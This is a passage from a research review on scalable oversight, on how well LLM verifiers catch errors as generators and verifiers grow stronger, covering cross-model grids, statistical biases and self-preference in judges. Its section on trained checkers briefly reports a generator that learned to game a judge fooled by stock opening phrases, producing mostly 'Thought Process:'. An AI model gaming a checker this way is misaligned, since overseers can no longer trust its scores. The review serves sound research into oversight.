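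If newer generators write longer answers, a fixed-verifier study with GPT-4o could show a decline that isn't caused by subtler errors. The same study with Claude Sonnet 4.5 might show almost no decline. These judges were comparing two answers, so the effect could be different for a verifier that sees one answer at a time. Experimenters can check for this effect by comparing answers of similar length, or by having one model rewrite all the answers in the same style without correcting their errors.

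### Frontier mathematics

Most of the problems Zhou and colleagues used have a short final answer. Pandit and colleagues tested whether stronger generators' errors are also harder to find in written proofs. Their benchmark uses 80 problems from ten mathematics competitions, and 78.5% of its solutions are to open-ended problems. A verifier usually cannot judge these solutions by comparing a final answer with its own, so it has to look for flaws in the argument.

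GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each generated solutions and acted as verifiers. All three caught errors most often in solutions from Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest generator. GPT-5, the strongest generator, wrote more fully correct solutions than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but GPT-5 and Gemini both caught the fewest errors in Gemini's solutions. A generator's accuracy is therefore an imperfect guide to how hard its errors are to catch.

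The TPR was also less predictable than in the study by Zhou and colleagues. Gemini accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions but only 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. A stronger generator may write correct proofs that are harder to follow, or a verifier may favour its own way of writing. These explanations are hard to separate with only three generators.

The grading rule also makes comparisons harder. Annotators marked a step as wrong if it depended on an earlier mistake, so a solution that goes wrong early can contain many wrong steps, and a verifier that spots the first mistake can reject all of them. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the most steps per solution, so some of the difference in detection could come from the length of its solutions and the position of its errors.

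A "fixed" verifier also needs a fixed reasoning budget. When Pandit and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120B from low to high, its balanced F1 score, the harmonic mean of the TPR and the error detection rate, rose from 61.5 to 74.6. For the smaller gpt-oss-20B it rose from 59.7 to 70.9, but majority voting over up to 16 low-effort verdicts made almost no difference. An organisation may therefore be able to offset some of the decline by letting its existing checker reason longer about each solution.

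### How trained checkers age

Companies often train checkers on right and wrong answers from the generators available at the time. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when newer generators arrive. They divided nine generators into two groups. The weaker, mostly older generators solved 17% to 26% of problems in the mathematics dataset DeepScaleR, and the stronger, mostly newer ones solved 42% to 50%. They then trained three models as checkers, using three training methods for each.

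The judge always saw one correct and one wrong answer from the same generator and had to choose between them, so the generator's accuracy could not directly affect the score. All nine judges trained on the weaker group's answers did worse on the stronger group's answers. Training on the stronger group's answers instead always improved performance on those answers, by up to 7.6 points.

The results also help to separate two reasons why a checker might decline. Stronger generators' errors may be harder for any judge to detect, or their answers may be unfamiliar to a judge that trained on older ones. Let d be the number of points lost because the errors are harder, and m the number lost because the answers are unfamiliar. Then

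change when a judge trained on weak answers moves to strong ones = −d − m

change when a judge trained on strong answers moves to weak ones = d − m.

Eight of the nine judges trained on strong answers did worse on weak ones, whereas they would have done better if harder errors were the only cause, so m was larger than d. This loss was generally smaller than the loss in the other direction, so d was above zero. Both causes therefore seem to contribute on DeepScaleR, and unfamiliarity matters more. This reasoning assumes that unfamiliarity lowers performance by the same number of points in both directions.

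The retraining results are encouraging for organisations that can retrain their checkers. For two of the three models, training an existing judge further on the newer answers worked about as well as training a new judge on them from the start. Judges trained on newer answers also did about as well on older answers as the judges they would replace. But nearly all the judges did worse on questions that had not appeared in their training, and a checker in use has to handle new questions as well as new generators.

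A checker can become unreliable much faster if the generator trains against it. *Checking the Checkers* describes a judge that stock opening phrases could fool. The generator learned to exploit this, and 94% of its outputs became just the words "Thought Process:". These errors were obvious, and most other checkers would presumably have rejected them.

### Fixed answer sets age too

Fixed-answer benchmarks have the opposite problem, because the verifiers improve while the errors stay the same. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), for example, uses the 200 solutions from *Hard2Verify* to test a proof-checking method built on GPT-5.4 mini, which is newer than the three models that wrote the solutions. This is a fair way to compare checking methods, but a high score on errors made by 2025 models would not show that a method can catch the errors of newer ones.

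*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* shows how much the choice of generator can matter by replacing GPT-4o's flawed answers with ones from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 200 items included 50 of each error type. The table shows how many percentage points the seven judges lost and how closely their ranking on the new answers matched their ranking on the old ones (1 means an identical order).

| Test | Average loss | Range across judges | Rank correlation |
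|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | 32.6 | 22.0 to 40.0 | 1.00 |
| Reversed logic | 13.1 | 3.0 to 24.0 | 0.91 |
| Overstated claims | 11.6 | 5.0 to 26.0 | 0.84 |
| Missing conditions | 8.9 | 4.9 to 16.0 | 0.25 |
| All errors, right in both answer orders | 22.7 | 12.5 to 34.2 | 0.93 |

The overall loss of 17.8 points is the mean of these five rows. The rankings stayed mostly the same except for missing conditions, where all the judges' scores on the new answers were within ten points of one another, so small differences could easily change the order.

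The losses show that a benchmark score can change greatly when a different model writes the errors, even if the questions and error types are the same. Both models were told to write a flawed answer, so it does not follow that Claude Sonnet 4.5's natural mistakes are subtler than GPT-4o's.

The losses also varied between judges. Averaged over the five tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 9.7 points, GPT-4o lost 24.2 and Llama-3.3-70B lost 24.8. Subtracting the same number from every judge's score on an old benchmark therefore doesn't reliably give its score on a new one. Subtracting 17.8 points, for example, would overestimate GPT-4o's new score by 6.4 points and underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 8.1.

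Rankings are less reliable if the questions change too. On a difficult subset of the benchmark in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose correctly in both answer orders on 86.0% of items and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 62.3%. On JudgeBench, which focuses more on reasoning, mathematics and programming, Claude scored 68.3% and Gemini 86.8%.

Comparing the best scores on different benchmarks can therefore give a false impression of progress or decline. In October 2025, GPT-5 had a balanced F1 score of 89.5 when judging whole solutions in *Hard2Verify*. In July 2026, the best model on the proof-checking test in *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 65.1. The lower score does not mean that models had become worse at checking proofs, because the problems and proofs were different and the later test also required the verifier to find the right error and explain it correctly.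 In both benchmarks, however, accepting flawed proofs was a bigger problem than rejecting valid ones.

To track progress, benchmark makers could run several older verifiers on each new set of answers. Suppose an old verifier scores 85% on the old set and 65% on the new one, while a new verifier scores 80% on the new set. The new verifier is 15 points better on the same answers, although comparing its 80% with the old verifier's original 85% would suggest a decline. The old verifier's drop from 85% to 65% shows how much harder the new answers are for that verifier. Running several old verifiers would show whether others drop by a similar amount, and keeping the questions the same would show how much of the drop comes from the new generators.

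## Cross-model grids: every verifier on every generator

Running several old verifiers on a new set of answers produces a small grid. A full grid tests every verifier on every generator, so it measures both slopes and any interaction between them. Each diagonal cell can also be compared with the same verifier's results on other models' answers and with other verifiers' results on the same answers.

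Two grids from 2022 and 2023 showed both slopes before the grids by Song and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues did.

### Five critics and five sets of summaries

For their grid, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained each of five models both to write summaries and to critique them, so that the generator and the critic had the same underlying knowledge. The main task was to summarise one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. People judged whether each critique pointed out a real flaw.

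The score in each cell is the share of critiques that people found helpful, among summaries in which people had already found a flaw. This differs from an error detection rate because the critic must critique every summary, even a perfect one, so it cannot raise its score by being strict in general.

Larger models' summaries were harder to critique, but larger models also wrote more helpful critiques of the same summaries. Along the diagonal, where each model critiqued its own summaries, helpfulness rose with scale, so critics improved faster than flaws became harder to point out. The paper describes the same competing trends for models that only judge whether an answer is flawed. As models grow, their judgments get better in absolute terms, but the flawed answers may also get subtler.

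OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) concluded that scale improves critique-writing more than summary-writing. The grid supports a narrower claim, because its generator slope measures how hard the remaining flaws are to point out, not how good the summaries are. The summaries improved too, with the share in which people found no flaw rising from under 15% for the weakest models to over 30% for the strongest.

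The grid may understate the generator slope, because people miss flaws. In a separate experiment with longer texts, people found flaws in 54% of the best model's summaries unaided and in 78% when they could see model-written critiques. If the missed flaws are subtle and larger models produce more of them, the grid leaves out many of the hardest cases. The training data also contained more critiques of larger models' answers, although Saunders and colleagues thought this had little effect.

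They saw "no strong reason to believe positive critique scaling to be a fundamental trend". The results were less clear on four synthetic tasks, including adding six-digit numbers and alphabetizing words. They also did not know whether the trend would hold if models were trained with reinforcement learning to both answer and critique, since a new training method could change either slope.

### Generating, discriminating and critiquing

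Saunders and colleagues also measured three abilities on a common scale. G is the average quality of a single answer. D is the average quality when the model writes two answers and keeps the one it rates less likely to be flawed. C is the average quality when the model critiques both answers, a person judges how serious each criticism is, and the answer with the less serious flaw is kept. The GD gap, D minus G, is therefore the gain from using the model's own verification to choose between two answers.

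They had the model choose between two answers to the same question, instead of measuring the accuracy of its verdicts, because choosing needs no cut-off. The share of flawless answers varied so much between models that a cut-off suited to one model's answers would have been too strict or too lenient for another's.

The GD and GC gaps were positive unless a model could not do the task at all, and on summaries they may have grown slightly with scale. The CD gap, which is D minus C, was positive on summaries and about the same at every scale, so larger models could still detect flaws that they did not put into words. On addition and reading comprehension the CD gap was negative, possibly because a program checked each critique against the truth, which let a model benefit from a lucky guess about where the flaw was.

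These are all same-model measurements, so a change in the GD gap could come from a change in either slope. The CD gap is easier to interpret because it compares two ways of checking the same answers. Subtler flaws make both kinds of checking harder, though not necessarily by the same amount.

### Why the task decides which slope wins

*Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested five sizes of Google's PaLM-2, labelled XXS to L because Google had not disclosed the parameter counts. Each model judged answers from all five. The researchers sampled one correct and one wrong answer per question from each generator, so a verifier that guessed would be right half the time.

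On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, larger models were better at judging their own answers. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, and HumanEval, a set of programming problems, models of every size stayed near chance when judging their own answers. Larger models were still generally good at judging smaller models' answers.

Luo and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the causes of the errors. Wrong answers in mathematics are often slips, which the model can still find by checking its calculation, whereas wrong answers on TruthfulQA often reflect misconceptions that remain when the model checks its answer. A larger verifier can correct a smaller model's misconceptions, so the verifier slope may be positive away from the diagonal. But when each model checks itself, upgrading the verifier also upgrades the generator, and the two share any misconceptions that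 remain.

The fixed-answer results fit this account. On a TruthfulQA benchmark that pooled answers from the three largest models, PaLM-2-L checked answers clearly better than chance and the smaller models did not. Checking on TruthfulQA therefore appears to improve with scale when judged by this benchmark alone, but not when judged by the diagonal alone.

The way Luo and colleagues chose answers may also have pulled the diagonal towards chance. For GSM8K and TruthfulQA, they took wrong answers that matched the generator's most common mistake, and their benchmark favours questions on which the correct answer and that mistake come up about equally often. If a model gives each of them 40% of the time, and checks an answer by solving the problem again and comparing, it will accept 40% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Its accuracy will then be 50% whatever its size. A rising diagonal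 on such questions would mean that larger models do more than solve the problem again.

### Fitting rows and columns

Analysis of a grid can begin without any measure of scale. The table below repeats the earlier example with an interaction. The row effect is the row's average minus the whole grid's average of 0.55, and the column effect is calculated the same way.

| Verifier ↓ / Generator → | g = 0 | g = 1 | g = 2 | Row effect |
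|---|---|---|---|---|
| v = 0 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| v = 1 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0 |
| v = 2 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.40 | +0.10 |
| Column effect | +0.20 | 0 | −0.20 | |

The row effects rank the verifiers, and the column effects rank the generators by how easy their errors are to catch. On average, a step up in the verifier adds 10 points and a step up in the generator subtracts 20.

The next step is to predict each cell by adding its row and column effects to 0.55, and then to subtract the prediction from the measured value. The remainders, or residuals, are:

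| Verifier ↓ / Generator → | g = 0 | g = 1 | g = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| v = 0 | −0.05 | 0 | +0.05 |
| v = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| v = 2 | +0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |

If the two effects were additive, every residual would be zero. In this grid, the strongest verifier does better than predicted on the weakest generator and worse than predicted on the strongest one, so its advantage shrinks as generators improve. Two of the three diagonal cells are also below zero, although the grid has no own-error effect. A constant own-error effect would lower the middle diagonal cell too, so the whole pattern of residuals matters, not only the diagonal average.

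To test whether the slopes vary, the analyst can fit a separate generator slope for each verifier. The slopes in this grid are −15, −20 and −25 points per step. With many models, adding one term for the product of the two scales and checking whether it improves the fit uses fewer parameters. Sampling error limits both tests. With 100 wrong answers per cell and a detection rate near 50%, the standard error of a cell is 5 points, as large as the residuals in the table. With 1,000 wrong answers per cell, it is 1.6 points.

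Whether a grid shows an interaction can depend on the units, as with the Elo ratings earlier. Many analysts use log odds, the logarithm of the rate divided by one minus the rate, because percentages cannot go below 0 or above 100. The table above still shows an interaction in log odds: moving from the weakest generator to the strongest lowers them by 2.60 for the strongest verifier and by 1.25 for the weakest. The original grid had no interaction in percentage points but has one in log odds, with falls of 1.79 and 1.25. An interaction that appears in only one of the two units deserves less weight.

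A column effect can also come from the verifier's cut-off. When Iyengar adjusted the cut-offs of 19 reward models to give the same TPR for a weaker and a stronger generator, the stronger generator's wrong answers no longer passed more often than the weaker one's. Analysts should therefore fit the TPR as well as the error detection rate. If the TPR rises and the error detection rate falls as generators improve, the verifier may be more lenient but no worse at telling right from wrong.

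### Cells that share questions and answers

The cells of a grid share data, so their results are not independent. All the verifiers in a column judge the same answers, and generators usually attempt the same questions. An unusually deceptive set of answers will lower every score in its column.

In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight judges. The judges accepted about half of the wrong answers on average, so if their verdicts had been independent, at most about 15% of the wrong answers would have fooled six or more.

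Treating different verifiers' verdicts on the same answer as independent makes the results look far too precise. For example, 15 verifiers might judge the same 100 wrong answers and catch half of them. If the 1,500 verdicts were independent, the column average would have a standard error of 1.3 points. If the verdicts of any two verifiers on the same answer have a correlation of 0.4, the standard error is 3.3 points, and no number of extra verifiers would bring it below 3.2. Using more answers would help much more, since spreading the same 1,500 verdicts over 500 answers, with three randomly chosen verifiers for each, would reduce the standard error to 1.7 points.

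Jin and colleagues show how to include the dependence in the analysis. Their six models gave 122,364 verdicts, but these covered only 20,394 wrong answers to 4,646 questions. They modelled the log odds that a verifier accepts a wrong answer as the sum of several effects:

- one for the verifier, because some models accept more answers than others;
- one for the generator, because some models' errors are more convincing;
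- one for the dataset;
- one for each verifier that applies only when it judges its own answers.

They also allowed for random variation between questions, between individual inputs and between verifiers on the same question. The last covers cases such as a verifier misreading an image and so misjudging every model's answer about it. Their models are similar in size, so they did not estimate scale slopes, but others could by replacing the separate verifier and generator effects with measures of scale.

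A simpler method is to resample whole questions, keeping all the answers and verdicts for each one, and then refit the model. Repeating this many times shows how much the slopes would vary with a different set of questions. The dependence helps when comparing two verifiers, because the difference between them is more precise if both judge the same answers than if each judges a separate set. With 100 answers each, detection rates near 50% and a correlation of 0.4 between their verdicts, the standard error of the difference is 5.5 percentage points instead of 7.1.

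### Which measure of scale to use

Row and column effects become slopes only when the analyst puts the models in order, and different measures can give different orders. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) provides an example. Its verifiers read each answer and produce a perplexity score rather than a verdict. Perplexity is high when the verifier assigns low probability to the answer's words, which suggests an error. The table shows how well this score separated right from wrong answers to TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, given here with a supporting passage. The verifier was Qwen2.5-7B throughout.

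| Generator | Parameters | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 billion | 41% | 0.82 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 43% | 0.77 |
| Llama-1B | 1 billion | 55% | 0.69 |

When the generators are ordered by accuracy, as they are here, errors become steadily harder to detect as the generators get stronger. If they were ordered by parameter count instead, the AUC would fall from 0.82 to 0.69 and then rise to 0.77. The accuracy order also depends on the version of the task. The two Llama models would swap places if the task were run without the passage, where Llama-3-8B was right 67% of the time and Llama-1B 42%.

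Task accuracy is usually the better measure for explaining why errors get past the verifier, so Zhou and colleagues put their models in a different order for each domain. Parameter count and training compute are better for predicting the results of a larger training run, because a developer knows them in advance. If two models are in the wrong order, both slopes between them have the wrong sign. Unequal spacing between models is a smaller problem. PaLM-2's size labels don't show how much larger M is than S, but replacing S with M first as generator and then as verifier still shows which upgrade has the larger effect.

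Model family can also distort the slopes, as it can in a fixed-verifier study. Testing several sizes from each family lets the analyst estimate slopes within families and add a term for related pairs. Models of different sizes within a family may still differ in training, as they do in Zhou and colleagues' grid, where the 3B, 8B and 70B Llama models come from three different releases.

### Cost and partial grids

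A full grid of n models needs n sets of answers and n² verification runs. Zhou and colleagues' 15 models required 225 runs, compared with 15 if each model had verified only its own answers. With 4,444 problems and eight answers per problem from each generator, the full grid comes to about 8 million verdicts, compared with about 530,000 for self-verification alone.

Human grading does not have to grow as fast as the grid, because the same grades can be used to score every verifier that only accepts or rejects answers. Critiques need more grading because each critic writes new text that someone has to assess, so Saunders and colleagues needed human ratings for all 25 of their pairings.

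Researchers who cannot run a full grid can still separate the slopes by choosing the cells carefully. The table assumes 15 models ordered by strength.

| Pairings tested | Runs | Separates the slopes? | Tests for interaction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model checks itself | 15 | No | No |
| The next stronger model checks each generator | 14 | No | No |
| One row and one column | 29 | Only without interaction | No |
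| The next weaker and next stronger models check each generator | 28 | Yes, if the slopes are steady | No |
| The weakest and strongest verifiers check every generator | 30 | Yes, on average | Between those two verifiers |
| Every verifier checks generators no stronger than itself | 120 | Yes | In that half of the grid |
| Every verifier checks every generator | 225 | Yes | Yes |

Checking each generator only with the next stronger model has the same weakness as the diagonal, even though the models in each pair differ, because both improve together. In the original three-by-three grid, the detection rate is 0.75 in both of these cells, as flat as the diagonal. Adding the next weaker verifier solves the problem. The detection rate for the middle generator's errors then rises from 0.45 with the weakest verifier to 0.75 with the strongest, a gain of 15 points per step. This design also avoids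 the diagonal, so an own-error effect cannot distort the slopes.

The most important case for scalable oversight is a weaker model checking a stronger one, which is left out when every verifier tested is at least as strong as the generator. Gorbett and Jana acknowledge this limitation of their own pairings. Extrapolating to the untested pairings is risky if the effect of verifier strength depends on generator strength.

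A partial grid can also split into separate blocks. If Llama models judge only Llama answers and Qwen models judge only Qwen answers, a higher detection rate in the Qwen block could mean that Qwen models are better verifiers or that errors in Qwen answers are easier to catch. Distinguishing these explanations requires some pairings between the families.

### How averaging can undo the work

Averages over complete rows or columns are safe, because every verifier has judged the same generators. Other averages can mix the slopes again.

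Plotting each cell against the capability gap (the verifier's strength minus the generator's) combines the verifier's effect and the generator's into one trend. Let b again be the points added by each step in the verifier and c the points removed by each step in the generator. Across a full grid, the trend is (b + c)/2. A grid with b = 15 and c = 15 has the same trend as one with b = 5 and c = 25, although better verifiers add three times as many points in the first grid. In an incomplete grid, the trend also depends on which cells are present. For example, it is c if all the verifiers are equally strong.

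Gorbett and Jana used this kind of plot. On TriviaQA with passages, a larger accuracy gap correlated with better error detection (0.63), and they concluded that a stronger verifier helps on such questions. They found no significant relation on GSM8K or on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. But many of their gaps are large because the generator is small. In the TriviaQA results above, the gap grows from 10 to 21 to 24 points and the AUC rises from 0.69 to 0.77 to 0.82, with the same verifier each time. Much of the relation may therefore arise because weaker generators make errors that are easier to detect. Comparing weak and strong verifiers on the same answers would test their conclusion directly.

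Leaving out the diagonal before averaging introduces a less obvious bias, because each verifier is then averaged over a different set of generators. In the original three-by-three grid, the weakest verifier averages 0.375 over the two strongest generators, the middle one averages 0.60 over the weakest and strongest, and the strongest one averages 0.825 over the two weakest. These averages suggest a gain of 22.5 points per step, when the true verifier slope is 15. With n equally spaced models, the bias is c/(n − 1), so it matters most in small groups.

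Lu and colleagues average this way when they study verification within a family, where each group has only a few models. Their cross-family averages are safer for comparing model sizes within one family, whose members all judge the same outside generators, than for comparing families. A verifier from a strong family is never tested on its own family's hard-to-catch errors, while verifiers from weaker families are. Subtracting each generator's column effect before averaging would correct for this, if the column effects come from a statistical model that also accounts for self-checking and family relationships.

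## Whether a model judges its own errors differently

A model that misreads a problem may misread it again when it checks its answer, and miss an error that another equally good checker would catch. This is one source of the own-error effect, in which a model accepts its own wrong answers more often than its general leniency and other verifiers' verdicts on the same answers would predict.

A model can judge its own errors differently without recognising them as its own. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a model judged its own wrong answers and wrong answers that the researchers supplied. Its verdicts depended on how plausible an answer was, not only on who wrote it. The model changed 75% of the hard supplied answers, 93% of the easy ones and 99% of those unrelated to the question. A model's own wrong answers tend to look plausible to it because it has already chosen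 them. Comparing them with obvious errors from elsewhere would therefore show a large difference that has little to do with authorship.

### A penalty that is not there

One way to look for an own-error effect is to compare each diagonal cell of the grid with the rest of its row. In the additive three-by-three grid, which contains no such effect, this comparison wrongly shows one for two of the three models.

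| Model | Detection rate, own errors | Average, other two models' errors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 0.60 | 0.375 | +0.225 |
| Middle | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Largest | 0.60 | 0.825 | −0.225 |

The largest model seems to do worse when it judges itself, and the smallest seems to do better. Both differences come from the averaging bias described in the previous section, because the largest model is paired only with weaker models and the smallest only with stronger ones. Plotting these differences against model size would make self-checking appear to get worse with scale.

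Comparing verifiers within a column reverses the pattern. The largest model catches 22.5 points more of its own errors than the other two models catch of those same errors, because it is the best checker. The smallest model catches 22.5 points fewer of its own errors than the other two do. Comparing verifiers on the same answers controls for the generator's strength but not for differences in strength between the verifiers.

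Testing more models would not remove the problem. If the models are evenly spaced, the strongest one's false penalty is always more than half of the total fall in detection from the weakest generator to the strongest. According to *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026), GPT-4o-mini accepted 12% of the wrong GSM8K answers from a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those from a model with 14 billion. GPT-4o-mini wrote none of these answers, so the 43-point difference cannot be an own-error effect. If models were spread evenly over that range, the strongest would show a false penalty of more than 21 points.

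Averaging over all the models works if the grid is complete and has no interaction, because the spurious positive and negative differences cancel. If every model in the example also caught five percentage points fewer of its own errors, the differences would be +0.175, −0.05 and −0.275, which average to the correct −0.05. But a researcher who wants the effect for one model, or its trend with scale, has to estimate the verifier and generator effects and subtract them.

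### Checking oneself, relatives and strangers

Lu and colleagues compared self-checking with checking other models' answers, using 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The main results come from 21 models post-trained as assistants or reasoners, which belong to four families: Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and versions of DeepSeek-R1. The other 16 are base models, which the researchers count as separate families.

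The nine datasets cover mathematics (GSM8K and AIME), common sense, graduate-level science, and general knowledge of the sciences and social sciences. The researchers also generated three sets of 1,000 problems each: logic formulas to satisfy, Sudoku grids with 12 missing cells, and four-by-four matrix multiplications. Each verifier reasoned step by step before giving its verdict. The researchers prompted it to act as a teacher marking a student's answer, so it was not told when the answer was its own.

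The researchers ran all 144 pairings of 12 of the smaller models to test how well verifier gain predicts the improvement from resampling. The correlation was stronger with ten attempts per problem than with three, as expected, since verifier gain assumes unlimited attempts.

When each verifier's results were averaged by setting, self-verification gave the smallest gains, verification within a family gave somewhat larger ones, and verification across families gave the largest. Models that were better at solving problems gained no more from checking their own solutions, but they were more useful for checking those of other families. They also accepted more errors from themselves and other models in their family, and slightly fewer from other families. Qwen3 and DeepSeek gained very little from self-verification.

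Post-training had a similar effect. It raised accuracy by 8.2% on average in Qwen2.5 and by 35.4% in Qwen3. When models in either family checked themselves, it raised false acceptance and lowered the gain. It also made both families better at checking models from other families, with a larger improvement in Qwen3.

Lu and colleagues suggest that verifiers favour answers that resemble their own. To test this, they converted the 12 smaller models' answers into numerical vectors that represent meaning, then measured the average similarity between each pair of models. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers from generators whose answers were more similar to their own. Across families, greater similarity was also associated with smaller gains, but within families the gains were too small to show a clear relation.

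Gains were also larger for mathematics, logic formulas and Sudoku than for knowledge questions or matrix multiplication, where checking an answer is no easier than computing it. Models gained more from other models' checks on tasks they solved more accurately, but they did not gain more from checking themselves on those tasks.

### Did the researchers control for generator strength?

The averages for the three settings do not adjust for generator strength. When a stronger model checks itself, both the generator and the verifier are stronger, so the comparison follows the diagonal. When it checks other families, it judges much the same generators as a weaker model would, so the comparison is close to a fixed-answer design. The two comparisons can show opposite trends even if no model treats its own errors differently.

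The additive grid shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the three models have accuracies of 30%, 60% and 90%, every verifier accepts 90% of correct answers, and the error detection rates are those in the grid. The gain formula then gives the following results.

| Model | Gain, own answers | Average gain, other two models' answers | Relative gain, own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 19.1 points | 6.5 points | 27% |
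| Middle | 17.1 points | 17.2 points | 43% |
| Strongest | 5.3 points | 36.9 points | 53% |

In a grid with no own-error effect, the strongest model gains the least from checking itself and adds the most when it checks others, which is the pattern Lu and colleagues report. It gains little because it makes few errors, and it helps the others because they make many errors that are easy to catch.

Even the average over all models is misleading when models are scored by gain. The three models gain an average of 13.8 points when they check themselves and 20.2 when the others check them. The bonuses and penalties cancel in detection rates but not in gains, because gain is not additive.

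A rise in false acceptance is harder to dismiss, though model strength can explain part of it. If the generator slope is steeper than the verifier slope, stronger models will accept more of their own errors and fewer of other models' errors, again even without an own-error effect. Post-training raises the same issue because it changes both the generator and the verifier when a model checks itself. The data probably include cases where a post-trained model checks its base version's answers, and the reverse, because the researchers count the two versions as different families. Those pairings would show how much of the change came from the new generator.

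Within the DeepSeek family, false acceptance rose with the verifier's size when models checked their relatives, which is difficult to explain by strength alone. The largest DeepSeek model has only weaker relatives to check, so in the additive grid it should accept far fewer of their errors than the smallest one does. Larger models may be more lenient towards their family, or they may accept more answers of every kind, since they also rejected fewer correct answers.

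The other result uses a second measure of similarity, the probability that the verifier assigns to the words of the generator's answers. For this measure, Lu and colleagues subtracted each generator's average over all verifiers, which largely removes the effect of generator strength because it compares verifiers that are judging the same model. Verifiers that assigned higher probability to a generator's answers still accepted more of its errors. The first measure can still be affected by generator strength because it covers right and wrong answers together, so two accurate models can look alike simply because both are usually right.

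These results make it likely that verifiers are somewhat lenient towards answers similar to their own, but they do not measure how large this leniency is or show that it grows with scale. A reanalysis of the existing data could address both questions. The 21 post-trained models give 441 verifier–generator pairings, enough to fit an effect for each verifier and each generator and then add terms for self-checking and model family.

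### Two opposite trends in self-checking

Song and colleagues found that the relative gain from self-checking rises with training compute, while Lu and colleagues found that stronger models gain no more than weaker ones, and sometimes less.

Part of the conflict comes from the papers' use of different scores. In the table above, the plain gain from self-checking falls from 19.1 to 5.3 points as models improve, but the relative gain rises from 27% to 53%. The same verdicts would therefore support either paper, depending on the score. Song and colleagues' results also suggest that the score matters, since their plain gains showed no clear trend among the larger Qwen-1.5 models. But the choice of score cannot explain the whole conflict, because if Qwen3 gains almost nothing from checking itself and still makes a fair number of errors, its relative gain is also close to zero.

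Lu and colleagues propose that newer models already check their work while solving a problem. They found phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" in 96% of answers from Qwen3 and 73% from DeepSeek, but in only 1–2% from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A second check has less to add if the first has already caught the errors the model can catch. But the evidence is a correlation across four families, and a model can write "wait" without finding a mistake.

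*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) gives some support to this explanation. It reports that models often fail to correct an error in their own unfinished output although they correct the same kind of error when someone else presents it. The average rate of this blind spot was 64.5%. Models trained on few examples of self-correction rarely wrote phrases that signal a correction, and adding such a phrase to their output made them correct more errors. Older models may therefore leave many errors that they would catch in a separate check, while reasoning models may fix more of them as they write.

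Checking while solving can also create an own-error effect. Suppose a model would get 40 of 100 problems wrong, but its checks during solving catch and fix 60% of those errors, leaving 16. If the model always gives the same verdict on the same error, a second check catches none of the 16. A second model with equal skill, whose misses are unrelated to the first model's, would still catch 60% of them. Because the first model has already fixed the errors it can recognise, it looks 60 percentage points worse than the second at judging its own errors, even though it has no preference for its own work.

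Post-training may also matter for other reasons. Song and colleagues used base models for their main results, and the rise in relative gain with model size disappeared in the assistant versions of Qwen-1.5 and Qwen-2.5. Lu and colleagues tested 12 base models from the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families but report how post-training changed the results, not whether relative gain rose with size among the base models. Checking that would be the most direct way to try to replicate Song and colleagues' finding.

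Another possibility is that the own-error effect grows with scale for reasons unrelated to solving-time checks. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) offer relevant evidence from a different task, in which a judge chooses the better of two answers. They measured how strongly the judge preferred its own answer when that answer was the worse one. As a control, they replaced that answer with another model's answer that had also lost to the same opponent. About half of the earlier self-preference findings they rechecked lost statistical significance.

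The control also reversed the trend with model size. The table shows results for Qwen2.5 judges on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests. The middle column is the average probability that the judge votes for its own worse answer, and the last column is that probability minus the corresponding one for the replacement answers.

| Judge | Vote for own worse answer | After subtracting the control |
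|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3B | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7B | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| 14B | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| 32B | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The smallest judge prefers its own worse answer about half the time, but it prefers other models' worse answers about as often, which is consistent with guessing. The largest judge makes this mistake less often, but a larger share of its remaining mistakes is specific to its own answers. The own-error effect therefore appears to grow with scale, though the control could explain part of the rise because it matches answers by whether they lost and ignores the margin. A 32B model's losing answers may be better than those of the weaker models that supply the replacements.

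Reasoning may reduce a judge's bias toward its own answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that stronger models prefer their own answers more, but largely because those answers are better. Harmful preference, where a judge favors its own answer although it is worse, persisted mainly on questions the judge had answered badly, and it decreased when judges reasoned at length before their verdict. Post-training that teaches longer reasoning could therefore make a model a fairer judge while leaving it with errors that are harder for it to catch.

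An experiment using base models of several sizes and their post-trained versions could separate the explanations. Each model would answer the same problems twice, once normally and once with its checks during solving suppressed, for example by blocking the phrases that begin them. Every model would then judge every set of answers, and the researchers would compare the judgments on problems that all the generators got wrong.

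| Explanation | Predicted result |
|---|---|
| Different scores | In the same data, relative gain rises with size but gain does not |
| Checks while solving | Suppressing them restores the gain from self-checking |
| Other effects of post-training | Relative gain rises with size only in base models, even with the checks suppressed |
| Growing own-error effect | The self-checking term grows with size after removing verifier and generator effects |

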